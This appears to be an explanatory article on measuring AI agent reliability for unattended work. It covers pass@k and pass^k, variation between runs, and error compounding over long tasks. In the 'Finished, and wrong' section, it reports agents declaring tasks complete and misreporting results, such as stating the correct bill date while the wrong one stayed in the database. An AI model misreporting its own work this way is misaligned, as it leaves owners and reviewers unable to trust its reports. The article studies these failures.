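# Are AI agents reliable enough to run unattended? How consistency over multi-step tasks is measured, and what the evidence shows

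## What does leaving an AI agent unattended require of it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through tools and reading the result of each. Given an invoice, for example, an agent can open it, look up the supplier and enter the bill in the accounts, whereas a chatbot would only answer a question about it. People use agents to write software, answer customers, make purchases and handle office paperwork, and a large part of the attraction is that nobody has to watch them. Fortune (2026), reporting on agents that work while their owners sleep, called this the "set-it-and-forget-it promise".

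A common claim is that an owner can leave an agent unattended only if it consistently completes about 95 percent of whole tasks, and that today's agents fall short. The threshold and the assessment of today's agents could each be wrong independently. Under a whole-task standard, an agent that books nineteen of twenty invoices correctly and loses the last has failed the task. "Consistently" is harder to define, and most published scores do not measure it because they come from a single attempt at each task.

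### One month of invoices

A bookkeeper at a small firm spends the first days of each month reconciling the previous month's books with bills, bank statements and payment notices. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounting test problems, breaks this work into parts. Each transaction becomes an entry that cites the documents behind it, and the entries add up to a balance sheet. When two documents contradict each other, the bookkeeper has to flag the conflict instead of choosing one without saying so.

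Now the firm gives this job to an agent. The language model at its core can only produce text, so it needs software that supplies tools, files and memory and carries out the actions specified in that text. This software is called the harness, and ready-made ones include Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. (An "evaluation harness" is software that sets up test tasks, records the attempts and verifies the results.) A step is one action together with its result. For example, the model outputs a request for the March bank statement, the harness fetches it, and the model reads it. A run is one complete attempt at the job, from the instruction to the final state of the books. Runs can take many steps. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 tasks from professional work in 23 real business applications, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, took more than 100 steps on 91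 of them.

A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, must then decide whether the run succeeded. Shi and colleagues use programs that query the accounting database for the expected bill, and a language model for things no fixed rule can judge, such as the quality of a report. *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a reconciliation job much like the firm's, with 35 starting files and 13 grading criteria that the agent never sees. A firm with real invoices has no answer key, because writing one would mean doing the month's reconciliation by hand.

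An agent's score can depend heavily on how strict the grader is. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) set agents 100 everyday tasks and passed a run only if it met every criterion. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5 percent of single attempts. One task was to pick a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, and 331 failed only because they did not name the files behind the choice. That omission would not matter to someone who just wanted a place to eat, but a similar one would matter to an auditor reviewing invoices, who cannot verify an entry without its supporting document.

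### Finished, and wrong

When a run crashes, the owner at least knows about it. But two of the runs that Shi and colleagues describe, both by Claude Opus 4.6, ended with the agent reporting success.

In one case, the agent had to approve an expense claim, enter the matching bill, dated 20 March 2026, and pay it. It entered 19 March. At step 124 it noticed the mistake and opened the bill to correct it. By step 165 it had paid the bill and ticked the task off its to-do list without checking the date again. At step 210 it finished by reporting that the bill was dated 20 March, though the date in the database was still 19 March. A one-day error matters little in the middle of a month, but at month's end it puts the cost in the wrong month's accounts.

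The other run concerned a client company, Arcturus Digital. The agent filled in the new-customer form incorrectly, so the accounting software created a customer record for a person, Elena Vasquez, and listed the company only as a detail on it. The agent then added two invoices, a payment and a further entry to that record. A balance report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the $55,000 the agent expected, and the agent declared the accounting complete. Anyone who later searched the customer list for the company would find no invoices and no balance. The agent lost 10 of the task's 33 points for this error, and six of the nine models that tried the task failed to create the company as a customer.

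Neither run triggered an alarm. Accounting software can require a bill to have a date, but it cannot check whether the date is right. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes the same problem one stage earlier, when software reads invoices from PDF files. An invoice number goes missing or an amount comes out blank, and the reconciliation that follows still finishes without an error message.

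An agent left alone for longer also builds on its own mistakes. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports a test in which models from mid-2025 kept a real software company's books for a year. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of those of human accountants. Later the gap grew to more than 15 percent, or roughly half a million dollars. Those models are old now, but errors can carry over in this way with any model, because each month's books start from the previous month's figures.

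### With and without a reviewer

Such errors matter more in unattended use, where the agent's output is the final action, than in assisted use, where a person reads, corrects and approves it first. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own. They attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, which are far from perfectly reliable, to human review.

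However, the reviewer has to check the bill itself. Anyone who approved the expense run based on its closing summary would have approved the wrong date. If the reviewer has to open every bill, the agent saves much less time than it seemed to.

The harm an error can do varies just as widely. One interviewee told Fortune that present agents suit simple, low-stakes work that tolerates errors, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight and bringing back interesting tidbits. A company's core processes, by contrast, need results that somebody can verify and repeat. The 95 percent figure covers both kinds of job, which is one reason to be wary of it.

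### Two agents that succeed three times in four

Suppose the firm has 40 suppliers and treats each supplier's monthly reconciliation as one task. Agent A has a 75 percent chance of success each time it attempts any task. Agent B always gets the same 30 suppliers right and the same 10 wrong, say the ones that bill in foreign currencies. Averaged over tasks, both succeed on 75 percent of runs.

Over a year they are very different. With A, the chance that one supplier's books come out right in all twelve months is 0.75 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 3 percent. The firm can expect one clean supplier out of 40, perhaps two. With B it has 30. (Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed; here k is 12.)

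After a month or two of checking, B's owner knows which suppliers the agent fails on, and can give the foreign bills to a clerk while the agent does the rest. Last month's failures don't help A's owner predict this month's, so she must check all 40 accounts every month or accept about ten bad ones without knowing which. Rabanser and colleagues likewise note that failures allow targeted debugging and guardrails only when they occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. They also point to a harm that averages don't show. If an airline's agent approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two, it treats equal customers unequally, and the airline may be liable.

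B's advantage depends on its failures being identifiable in advance. If its ten failures had nothing in common that anyone could see beforehand, its record with old suppliers wouldn't help predict how it would handle a new one. A would have the advantage if a trustworthy grader could check its work. Its owner could then rerun whatever failed, and up to three attempts per task would raise success to about 98 percent, while B would keep failing the same ten tasks. For real invoices the only such grader is the clerk, so A's advantage is mostly theoretical.

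Real agents fall between A and B. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs a reported problem in open-source software and automated tests check the repair. Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model, solved 63.5 percent of tasks on an average run in one harness. From the ten runs, they estimated that it would solve 49.1 percent of tasks in all five of five attempts. That figure would have been about 10 percent if Devstral-2 had failed at random with the same probability on every task, as A does, and 63.5 percent if it had always failed the same tasks. Devstral-2 was therefore much closer to B, but on about 27 percent of tasks, five attempts would still include both successes and failures.

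The 95 percent claim can be read both ways. An agent that averages 95 percent might always fail the same one task in twenty, or it might fail every task one time in twenty. The word "consistently" suggests that a 95 percent average isn't enough, and that the agent should get each task its owner gives it right about nineteen times in twenty.

### Why identical runs differ

Language models are designed so that their responses to the same prompt can vary. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software that runs the model draws one at random, favouring the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which should make every run the same.

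A model can produce different text from the same input because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change that order. The resulting difference is tiny, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

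Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much variation remains. They ran three models in two harnesses, at temperature zero and at the temperature each model's developers recommend, for a total of 60,000 runs. Scores on the same 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten passes, and temperature zero never reduced the variation. In one harness, it also lowered the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved to 20.4 percent, from 31.4 percent at the recommended temperature. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, do not let the user set a temperature, so owners of newer agents often lack this option.

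An agent's surroundings also change when it is used outside the laboratory. A website moves a button, a search service times out, or a database that used to return 2025-01-15 starts returning Jan 15, 2025. The owner still sees this as the same task. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made such changes and injected faults into the agents' tools, and most of the models they tested still performed well. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning hurt many of them more. The tests covered only some of the disruptions an agent meets in use, so the good result on formats and faults is provisional. The finding about wording is a problem for a firm whose manager rewrites the month-end request each time.

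Small differences between runs grow because everything an agent writes and reads becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next token. One changed word shifts the probabilities of all that follow. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs typically diverge within the first 1 percent of their length. In one pair of runs, both at temperature zero, the agent had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code around the problem and solved the task.

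Long office tasks contain many more such forks. Shi and colleagues restored every application to the same starting state before each run, so the setup could not explain the differences between runs. On the expense claim with the troublesome date, the model Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 80 percent of the points on its first attempt, 70 percent on its second and 10 percent on its third. The researchers attribute such swings to early choices that an agent cannot undo. For example, an agent that spends fifty steps struggling with an unfamiliar form may not have enough steps left to finish the job.

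## How is consistency across repeated runs measured?

Researchers measure consistency by giving an agent the same task several times, restoring the starting state before each run, and counting the successful runs. They summarise the counts in three scores with confusingly similar names.

Pass@1 is the share of single runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. It estimates the odds of success for an owner who starts the agent once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, so it measures whether the agent can do the task if it gets retries. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is the relevant score for a firm that gives the agent the same reconciliation every month.

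Agent A, the bookkeeping agent that fails at random, has a pass@1 of 0.75. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 0.98, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or 0.42. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number. The gap widens with more runs because pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0.

Pass@k is the older of the two. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to evaluate Codex, a model that writes code. It suits code because a programmer can run automated tests on all k programs and keep one that passes. The firm has no such tests for its invoices, so a high pass@3 is of little use there.

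### Estimating the scores from eight runs

Nobody knows an agent's true chance of success on a task, so researchers estimate the scores from a limited number of runs. The crudest way to estimate pass^4 is to run the task four times and see whether all four runs succeed, but the answer can then only be yes or no. A better way is to run the task more than four times and work out what share of all possible groups of four contains nothing but successes. For n runs with c successes, the formulas are:

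pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c,k) is zero if c is smaller than k.

Suppose an agent attempts one task eight times and succeeds six times. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of those groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Pass@4 is 1 because only two runs failed, so every group of four includes at least one success. When k is 1, both formulas give the success rate of 6/8.

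Four attempts can all fail even when the estimated pass@4 is 1. An agent with a true success rate of 75 percent fails all four in about one in 256 sets of four attempts. The formulas are unbiased, meaning that their estimates would average out to the true value if someone repeated the eight-run experiment many times, but any single estimate can still be well off.

Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. For the same eight runs, this shortcut gives (6/8)⁴, or 0.32, instead of 0.21. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that it amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so one success can count several times. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and attempts a task twice. Its true pass^2 is 0.25. The unbiased formula gives 1 in the quarter of experiments where both runs succeed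 and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.25. The shortcut gives 0.25 instead of 0 in the half of experiments with exactly one success, which raises its average to 0.375.

Some researchers use the shortcut anyway. If an agent solves a task in 19 of 20 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is zero, while the shortcut gives 0.36. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces a set of business tasks called Thinkingbox and runs each one 20 times. It reports the shortcut value so that such tasks don't score zero. Pass^k figures from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if both used the same formula.

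*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these formulas are valid only if earlier runs leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. An agent that pays a bill on its first run will find it already paid on its second unless someone resets the payment records. Runs can also share hidden conditions, such as a prompt template or cache state, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns. Eight runs in one afternoon may then agree with each other more than eight runs in eight different months, and so overstate the long-term consistency that matters to the firm.

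### The customer-service test that introduced pass^k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (June 2024). They argued that customer service agents need to get the same request right every time, across millions of conversations, and that pass@k doesn't measure this.

In τ-bench, the agent works for a fictional online shop or airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can access the database only through 15 tools, seven of which change its contents. A written policy sets the rules. For example, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. A second language model, GPT-4, plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees.

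In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent should return the bottle and tell her the two figures, $54.04 and $41.64. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected final state and searches the agent's messages for both numbers.

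Yao and colleagues wrote each set of instructions so that only one final state could be right, which let them grade thousands of conversations without reading them. The agent may ask its questions in any order and look up whatever it likes. The price is that some misconduct goes unnoticed. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, and an agent that skips this step can still pass. (Grading errors of this kind limit how high a reliability any benchmark can certify.)

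In τ-bench, the database, tools and task stay the same from run to run. The agent's temperature was zero, but the simulated customer's was 1, so the customer worded the request differently each time. Pass^k on this benchmark therefore reflects both how well the agent handles different phrasings and the agent's own randomness. Measuring both together is probably right for a shop, since real customers also vary their wording.

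GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models tested, succeeded in 61.2 percent of single runs on the shop tasks and 35.2 percent on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25 percent. These scores are out of date, as GPT-4o is now far behind the leading models, but later researchers adopted the measure.

People still mix up the two names. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives the GPT-4o result as 25 percent "pass@8", which is impossible for an agent with a pass@1 of 61 percent, because extra attempts can only raise the chance of at least one success. *Beyond Pass@k* describes another mistake, putting the number of test cases into the formula instead of the number of runs. A program that passes eight of ten tests is still a single run, so its result doesn't show how the next run would go.

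### Why the average can't be raised to the power k

GPT-4o's average success rate of 61.2 percent, raised to the eighth power, is 2 percent. Its actual pass^8 was about twelve times that, because tasks differ in difficulty and an agent's successes are concentrated on the easy ones.

Both bookkeeping agents average 75 percent, but their pass^3 scores are at opposite extremes for that average. Agent A's pass^3 is 0.42 on every supplier. Agent B's is 1 on 30 suppliers and 0 on the other ten, which averages to 0.75. An agent that always solved half its tasks and solved each of the others half the time would also average 75 percent, and its pass^3 would be (1 + 0.125)/2, or 0.56.

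Pass^k must be calculated for each task separately, then averaged across tasks. Raising the pooled average success rate to the power k treats every task as equally hard. If the runs of each task are independent, this underestimates pass^k unless the success rate is the same on every task, in which case the two figures are equal.

Real agents have a much higher pass^3 than the cube of their average success rate. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, where an agent operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2 percent of single runs and had a pass^3 of 61.2 percent, compared with 35 percent from cubing its average. GPT-5 averaged 57.6 percent and had a pass^3 of 45.4 percent, compared with 19 percent from cubing. Kimi 2.5, an open-weight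 model, averaged 50.8 percent and had a pass^3 of 35.7 percent, compared with 13 percent from cubing.

Taking the cube root of Claude's pass^3 also gives the wrong success rate for single runs, 85 percent. For a job run monthly for a year, an average success rate of 95 percent is compatible with a pass^12 anywhere from 54 percent, for an agent like A, to 95 percent, for one like B.

### Tasks solved always, sometimes and never

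Together, pass@k and pass^k sort tasks into three groups. Pass^k is the share of tasks an agent solves in all k runs, and one minus pass@k is the share it fails in all k. The agent solves the rest in some runs but not others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times per task and found a pass@10 of about 78 percent and a pass^10 of about 36 percent. GPT-5 therefore solved about 36 percent of the tasks in every run, about 22 percent in none, and about 42 percent in only some.

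The table shows the same division for five attempts per task. It covers the two imaginary bookkeeping agents and two coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Average run succeeds | Solved in all five | Solved in some | Solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (imaginary) | 75% | 23.7% | 76.2% | 0.1% |
| Agent B (imaginary) | 75% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
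| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |

DeepSWE-preview solves more tasks in only some runs than it does in every run, so its average of 34.4 percent depends heavily on chance. Devstral-2 is both more predictable and more capable.

Only the tasks that an agent always solves are candidates for unattended operation, but succeeding in all of five or even ten runs is weak evidence that it always will. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success on a task will succeed in all ten runs about 60 percent of the time. Adding runs can move a task from "always" or "never" solved to "sometimes" solved, but never the other way.

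The division also shows how a new version of an agent has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after additional training on the Thinkingbox tasks. Its average success rate rose in all five business areas, including from 48 to 62 percent in banking support. Pass@20 barely changed, while pass^k rose. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve occasionally, and had added few new ones. Greater dependability is the more useful gain for unattended work, but not every task benefited. Of the 104 banking tasks, 69 had a higher success rate after training and 28 had a lower one. Some of those 28 declines may be due to chance, but a bank that relied on a task with a real decline would have been better off with the old version.

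To catch such losses, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count the tasks that enter the "always" group, meaning those solved in all three runs, and subtract the tasks that leave it. When they made cosmetic changes to the desktop that were irrelevant to the tasks, Claude's average success rate fell only from 70.2 to 67.5 percent, but the number of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by a net 20.

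### The same result by a different path

Pass scores depend only on how a run ends. Two successful runs may have taken different actions, and researchers measure that difference separately by comparing the lists of actions.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) defines several measures of how similar two runs are, and they can give different scores for the same pair. Suppose an agent reads a bill, checks the supplier, enters the bill and pays it. On the next run it reads the bill, enters it, pays it and then checks the supplier. One measure compares which types of action occur in each run, and another compares how often each type occurs. Both would score these runs as identical. A third accounts for order by counting the edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) needed to turn one list of actions into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result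 from 1. Moving the supplier check to the end takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so the similarity is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. A firm would want the order-sensitive measure here, because checking a supplier after paying doesn't protect against a fraudulent bill.

Stricter methods count how many different action sequences occur. A drawback, according to *GraphACM* (2026), is that one extra action makes an otherwise identical run count as entirely different.

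*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The models mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on the edit-based measure. They were less consistent in the arguments they gave each tool, such as a date or a search phrase, with an average of 0.69. Where the tool sequences had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent elsewhere. Variation in the arguments had no significant relation to success.

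This would help a firm that doesn't know the right answers, because it can still compare tool sequences. But the result comes from models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that needed only a few tool calls. Vague requests also produced more varied paths than clear ones, so vagueness may explain part of the link by causing both the variation and the failures. The finding that arguments vary harmlessly surely doesn't carry over to accounting. When an agent dated the expense claim 19 March instead of 20 March, it made the right kind of entry with a wrong argument.

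Following the same steps on every run doesn't prove that an agent is correct, either. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that an agent may fail consistently. Agent B could handle every foreign bill in exactly the same way and get it wrong every month.

Variation is usually harmless in steps that only read something. An agent can open the bank statement or the bill first, provided it reads both. Variation matters more once a step changes something outside the agent. Yagubyan gives the example of an agent that sends a duplicate email or creates a conflicting calendar entry when somebody reruns it. Rabanser and colleagues observe that varying action sequences also complicate compliance auditing and change how an agent fails. An auditor wants to see that each payment went through the same controls, which a correct month-end balance doesn't establish. A failure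 that follows a different route each time is also hard for a developer to reproduce and fix.

### Partial credit, cost and time

Pass-or-fail scoring also ignores partial progress on long jobs, so an agent that finishes eight of ten parts gets the same zero as one that finishes a single part. Khanal and colleagues therefore add a score that gives weighted credit for each part completed. In one of their programming tasks, an agent gets 25 percent for finding out why a program queries its database too often, 35 percent for a fix, 20 percent for keeping the data intact and 20 percent for passing the tests. Such scores help researchers tell weak agents apart. They are less reassuring for unattended work, because a job left 80 percent done, say with bills entered twice and payments missing, can be worse than one never started.

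Two successful runs can differ greatly in cost and time. Rabanser and colleagues call steadiness in both "resource consistency" and point out that fluctuations make budgeting difficult. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online scoreboard based on their measures, reports large differences in token and computing use between runs of the same task. It also finds that agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order. An agent that usually takes an hour but occasionally takes nine could cause the firm to miss the month-end deadline, even if its average time is acceptable.

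Failed runs also cost money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost of all runs, including the effort of recovery and review, by the number of successes. On τ-bench, GPT-4o cost about 38 cents per shop task and succeeded 61.2 percent of the time, which comes to about 62 cents per success. This figure excludes the time spent finding the failed runs. If a bookkeeper did the checking, that time would probably cost far more than the runs.

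Some published "consistency" scores combine several of these measures. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton group twelve reliability metrics into four dimensions, one of which is consistency, and calculate it by weighting outcomes, paths and resources equally. Their outcome measure rewards runs that end the same way, whether in success or failure, so an agent that failed every task by the same path, using the same resources, would get a perfect consistency score. Pass^k better fits the claim about 95 percent of whole tasks, because it counts a task as passed only when every run succeeds.

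## How does the chance of success fall as a task gets longer?

Pass^k multiplies the chances of success across repeated runs of a task, and a similar multiplication applies to the steps within a single run. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then p^n.

An agent that succeeds on 95 percent of steps completes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. To complete a 100-step task 95 percent of the time, it needs a per-step success rate of 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95 percent, which is one failure in roughly 2,000 steps. The expense claim on which Claude Opus 4.6 got the date wrong took 210 steps. Completing a task of that length 95 percent of the time would require a per-step success rate of about 99.98 percent.

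| Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task | Longest task completed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 1 step |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 51 steps |
| 99.95% | 99% | 95% | 102 steps |

The last column uses a rearrangement of the rule from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). The longest task an agent can complete with probability s has ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest manageable task about ten times longer. People often cite p^n as grounds for pessimism. Sinha and colleagues compare the rule's assumptions to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They are more hopeful, because small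 gains per step also compound.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, came close to testing the rule directly. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. A single wrong digit would make the code wrong. If the model got each step right 99 percent of the time, the rule predicts that 14 percent of runs would succeed. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code (62 percent) got it right, which is equivalent to a success rate of about 99.75 percent per step.

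However, another 71 runs on those servers never produced a code. Some were development runs that the researchers aborted, but counting all 71 as failures would cut the success rate to 20 percent. The failures didn't look like independent errors. Nearly half of the 71 runs stopped within the first 24 calls, and in seven of the longer runs the model skipped from round 39 of the procedure to round 48.

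### Mistakes that agents repair

An agent that enters the wrong date on a bill and corrects it before paying hasn't failed. Let r be the share of errors that the agent repairs. A step then ruins the task with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of completing n steps becomes:

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 causes the task to fail. The agent then completes a 100-step task about 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if it repairs no errors. To reach 95 percent, it would have to repair about 19 in 20 errors.

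A small model repairs far fewer errors than that. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, checked Qwen3-8B's runs on two sets of tool-using tasks. It found errors in 79 percent of runs on one set and 96 percent on the other. Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.7 percent of its faulty steps, and it repaired every error in only 14.2 percent of the runs that had any. In the formula, a repair rate of 18.7 percent raises the chance of success over 100 steps only from 37 percent to 44 percent.

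Larger and newer models may do much better. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of error recovery, counts the calls to the agent per complete recovery, including calls made in failed attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls, while Llama-3.3-70B, a much older model, needed 415.

The formula also treats every correction as permanent. Most corrections in *SecondChance* lasted, but on one set of tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected an error later undid the correction. Even when the harness supplied the correction, 20 of 180 runs undid it at least once.

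Agents also succeed less often in runs where they repair errors than in runs without errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0 percent where they repaired some, and 20.6 percent where they repaired none. Partial repair therefore seems to help little. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of full repair, because agents may have repaired every error mostly on easier tasks. There was some sign that agents learned within a run. When an agent met the same type of error again, it recovered at least as quickly as the first time in 79.4 percent of cases.

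An agent that checks its work only at the end will often be too late to repair an error, because the chance to recover can pass before the error is visible. *PIVOT* (2026) studied failed attempts at planning trips. A rule-based check found a contradiction in 27 of the 112 failed plans. In all 27, the agent had looked up the right value earlier and wrote the wrong one only when it put the final plan together. The researchers also restarted failed runs from different points to find the last one from which the agent could still succeed. In the 20 cases where they could locate this point, it came partway through the run in 14, at the first step in four and at the last step in two. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that operate a desktop computer. Training on 8,577 examples of recovery made a model better at recognising errors and repairing part of the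 damage, but full recovery remained difficult when the model took over late in a run.

### Uneven steps and clustered errors

In *When to Intervene?*, agents still completed the task in about a fifth of the runs where they repaired none of their errors, so some errors are harmless. An agent loses only a little time if it opens the wrong folder and finds nothing there, but it has failed if it pays the wrong supplier.

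A single hard step can also affect the chance of success more than all the others together. Suppose 99 steps of a job are almost perfect and the last, deciding how to treat an unusual foreign bill, goes right 80 percent of the time. Improving the other 99 cannot raise the job's success rate above 80 percent. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) makes this point about a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, which often depend on one correct insight rather than a long, error-free derivation. The number of steps in such jobs is a poor guide to the chance of success.

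When errors cluster, p^n underestimates the chance of success if p is an average. Suppose an agent averages one error per 100 steps, so p is 0.99. If the errors are independent, 37 percent of its 100-step runs will be free of errors. But if one run in 20 contains 20 errors and the rest contain none, 95 percent will be. Concentrated failures raise pass^k in the same way.

On a task that allows no mistakes, an agent whose first mistake triggers others does no worse than p^n, because the first mistake has already ruined the run. The later mistakes matter when the agent could otherwise have repaired the first, or when the job consists of separate parts, such as 40 suppliers' accounts, and a mistake in one account leads to mistakes in the next.

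### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They distinguished planning, or deciding what steps to take, from execution, or carrying them out. Someone booking a flight might plan to compare times, baggage rules and reviews, and then has to do it for each flight without losing track. An agent that fails a long task might have planned or executed it badly, so the researchers removed the planning to test execution alone.

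In one experiment, each model was given a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open-weight models in the experiment, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, its chance of making no mistakes would have taken about 69 turns to fall to half.

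The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. This could have been because the text they had to read kept growing, or because it contained their own wrong answers. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect after a history without errors, but did worse the more errors it contained. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error. Larger models coped better with length but were no less affected by errors.

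Reasoning largely removed the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models that didn't reason.

In another test, models had to add up as many numbers as possible in one turn while staying at least 80 percent accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 failed beyond six numbers. GPT-5's result is equivalent to about 99.99 percent accuracy per step, so by 2025 one model exceeded the 99.95 percent that a 100-step job requires, at least on mechanical work. Sinha and colleagues caution that a model could split such a sum into parts that don't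 depend on each other. They also say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent chooses among many possible actions.

Later results suggest that reasoning is a weaker remedy. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested how reasoning models solve problems when their context contains errors. On competition mathematics from 2024, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 66.2 to 25.0 percent, even with an outside signal that something was wrong. Nemotron-32B's score fell only from 83.8 to 76.9 percent, and Qwen3-8B's improved on one other set of problems. A wrong total in two-digit addition may be easier for models to ignore than a wrong idea in a difficult proof.

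Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, followed up by testing which part of a repetitive job fails first. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, worked through 400 ledger records. It had to keep a count of them, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any record it had seen before. On each of two computers, the count stayed right for all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. The chance of a first mistake in spotting repeats rose from about 0.2 percent a step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second, partly because the later repeats were of records from much further back. A single figure for accuracy per step would not show this difference.

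The count was less robust than it looked. When Serval added ten to it partway through, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before each message corrected the count within two steps. When he inserted irrelevant text before each record instead, the count went wrong in every run.

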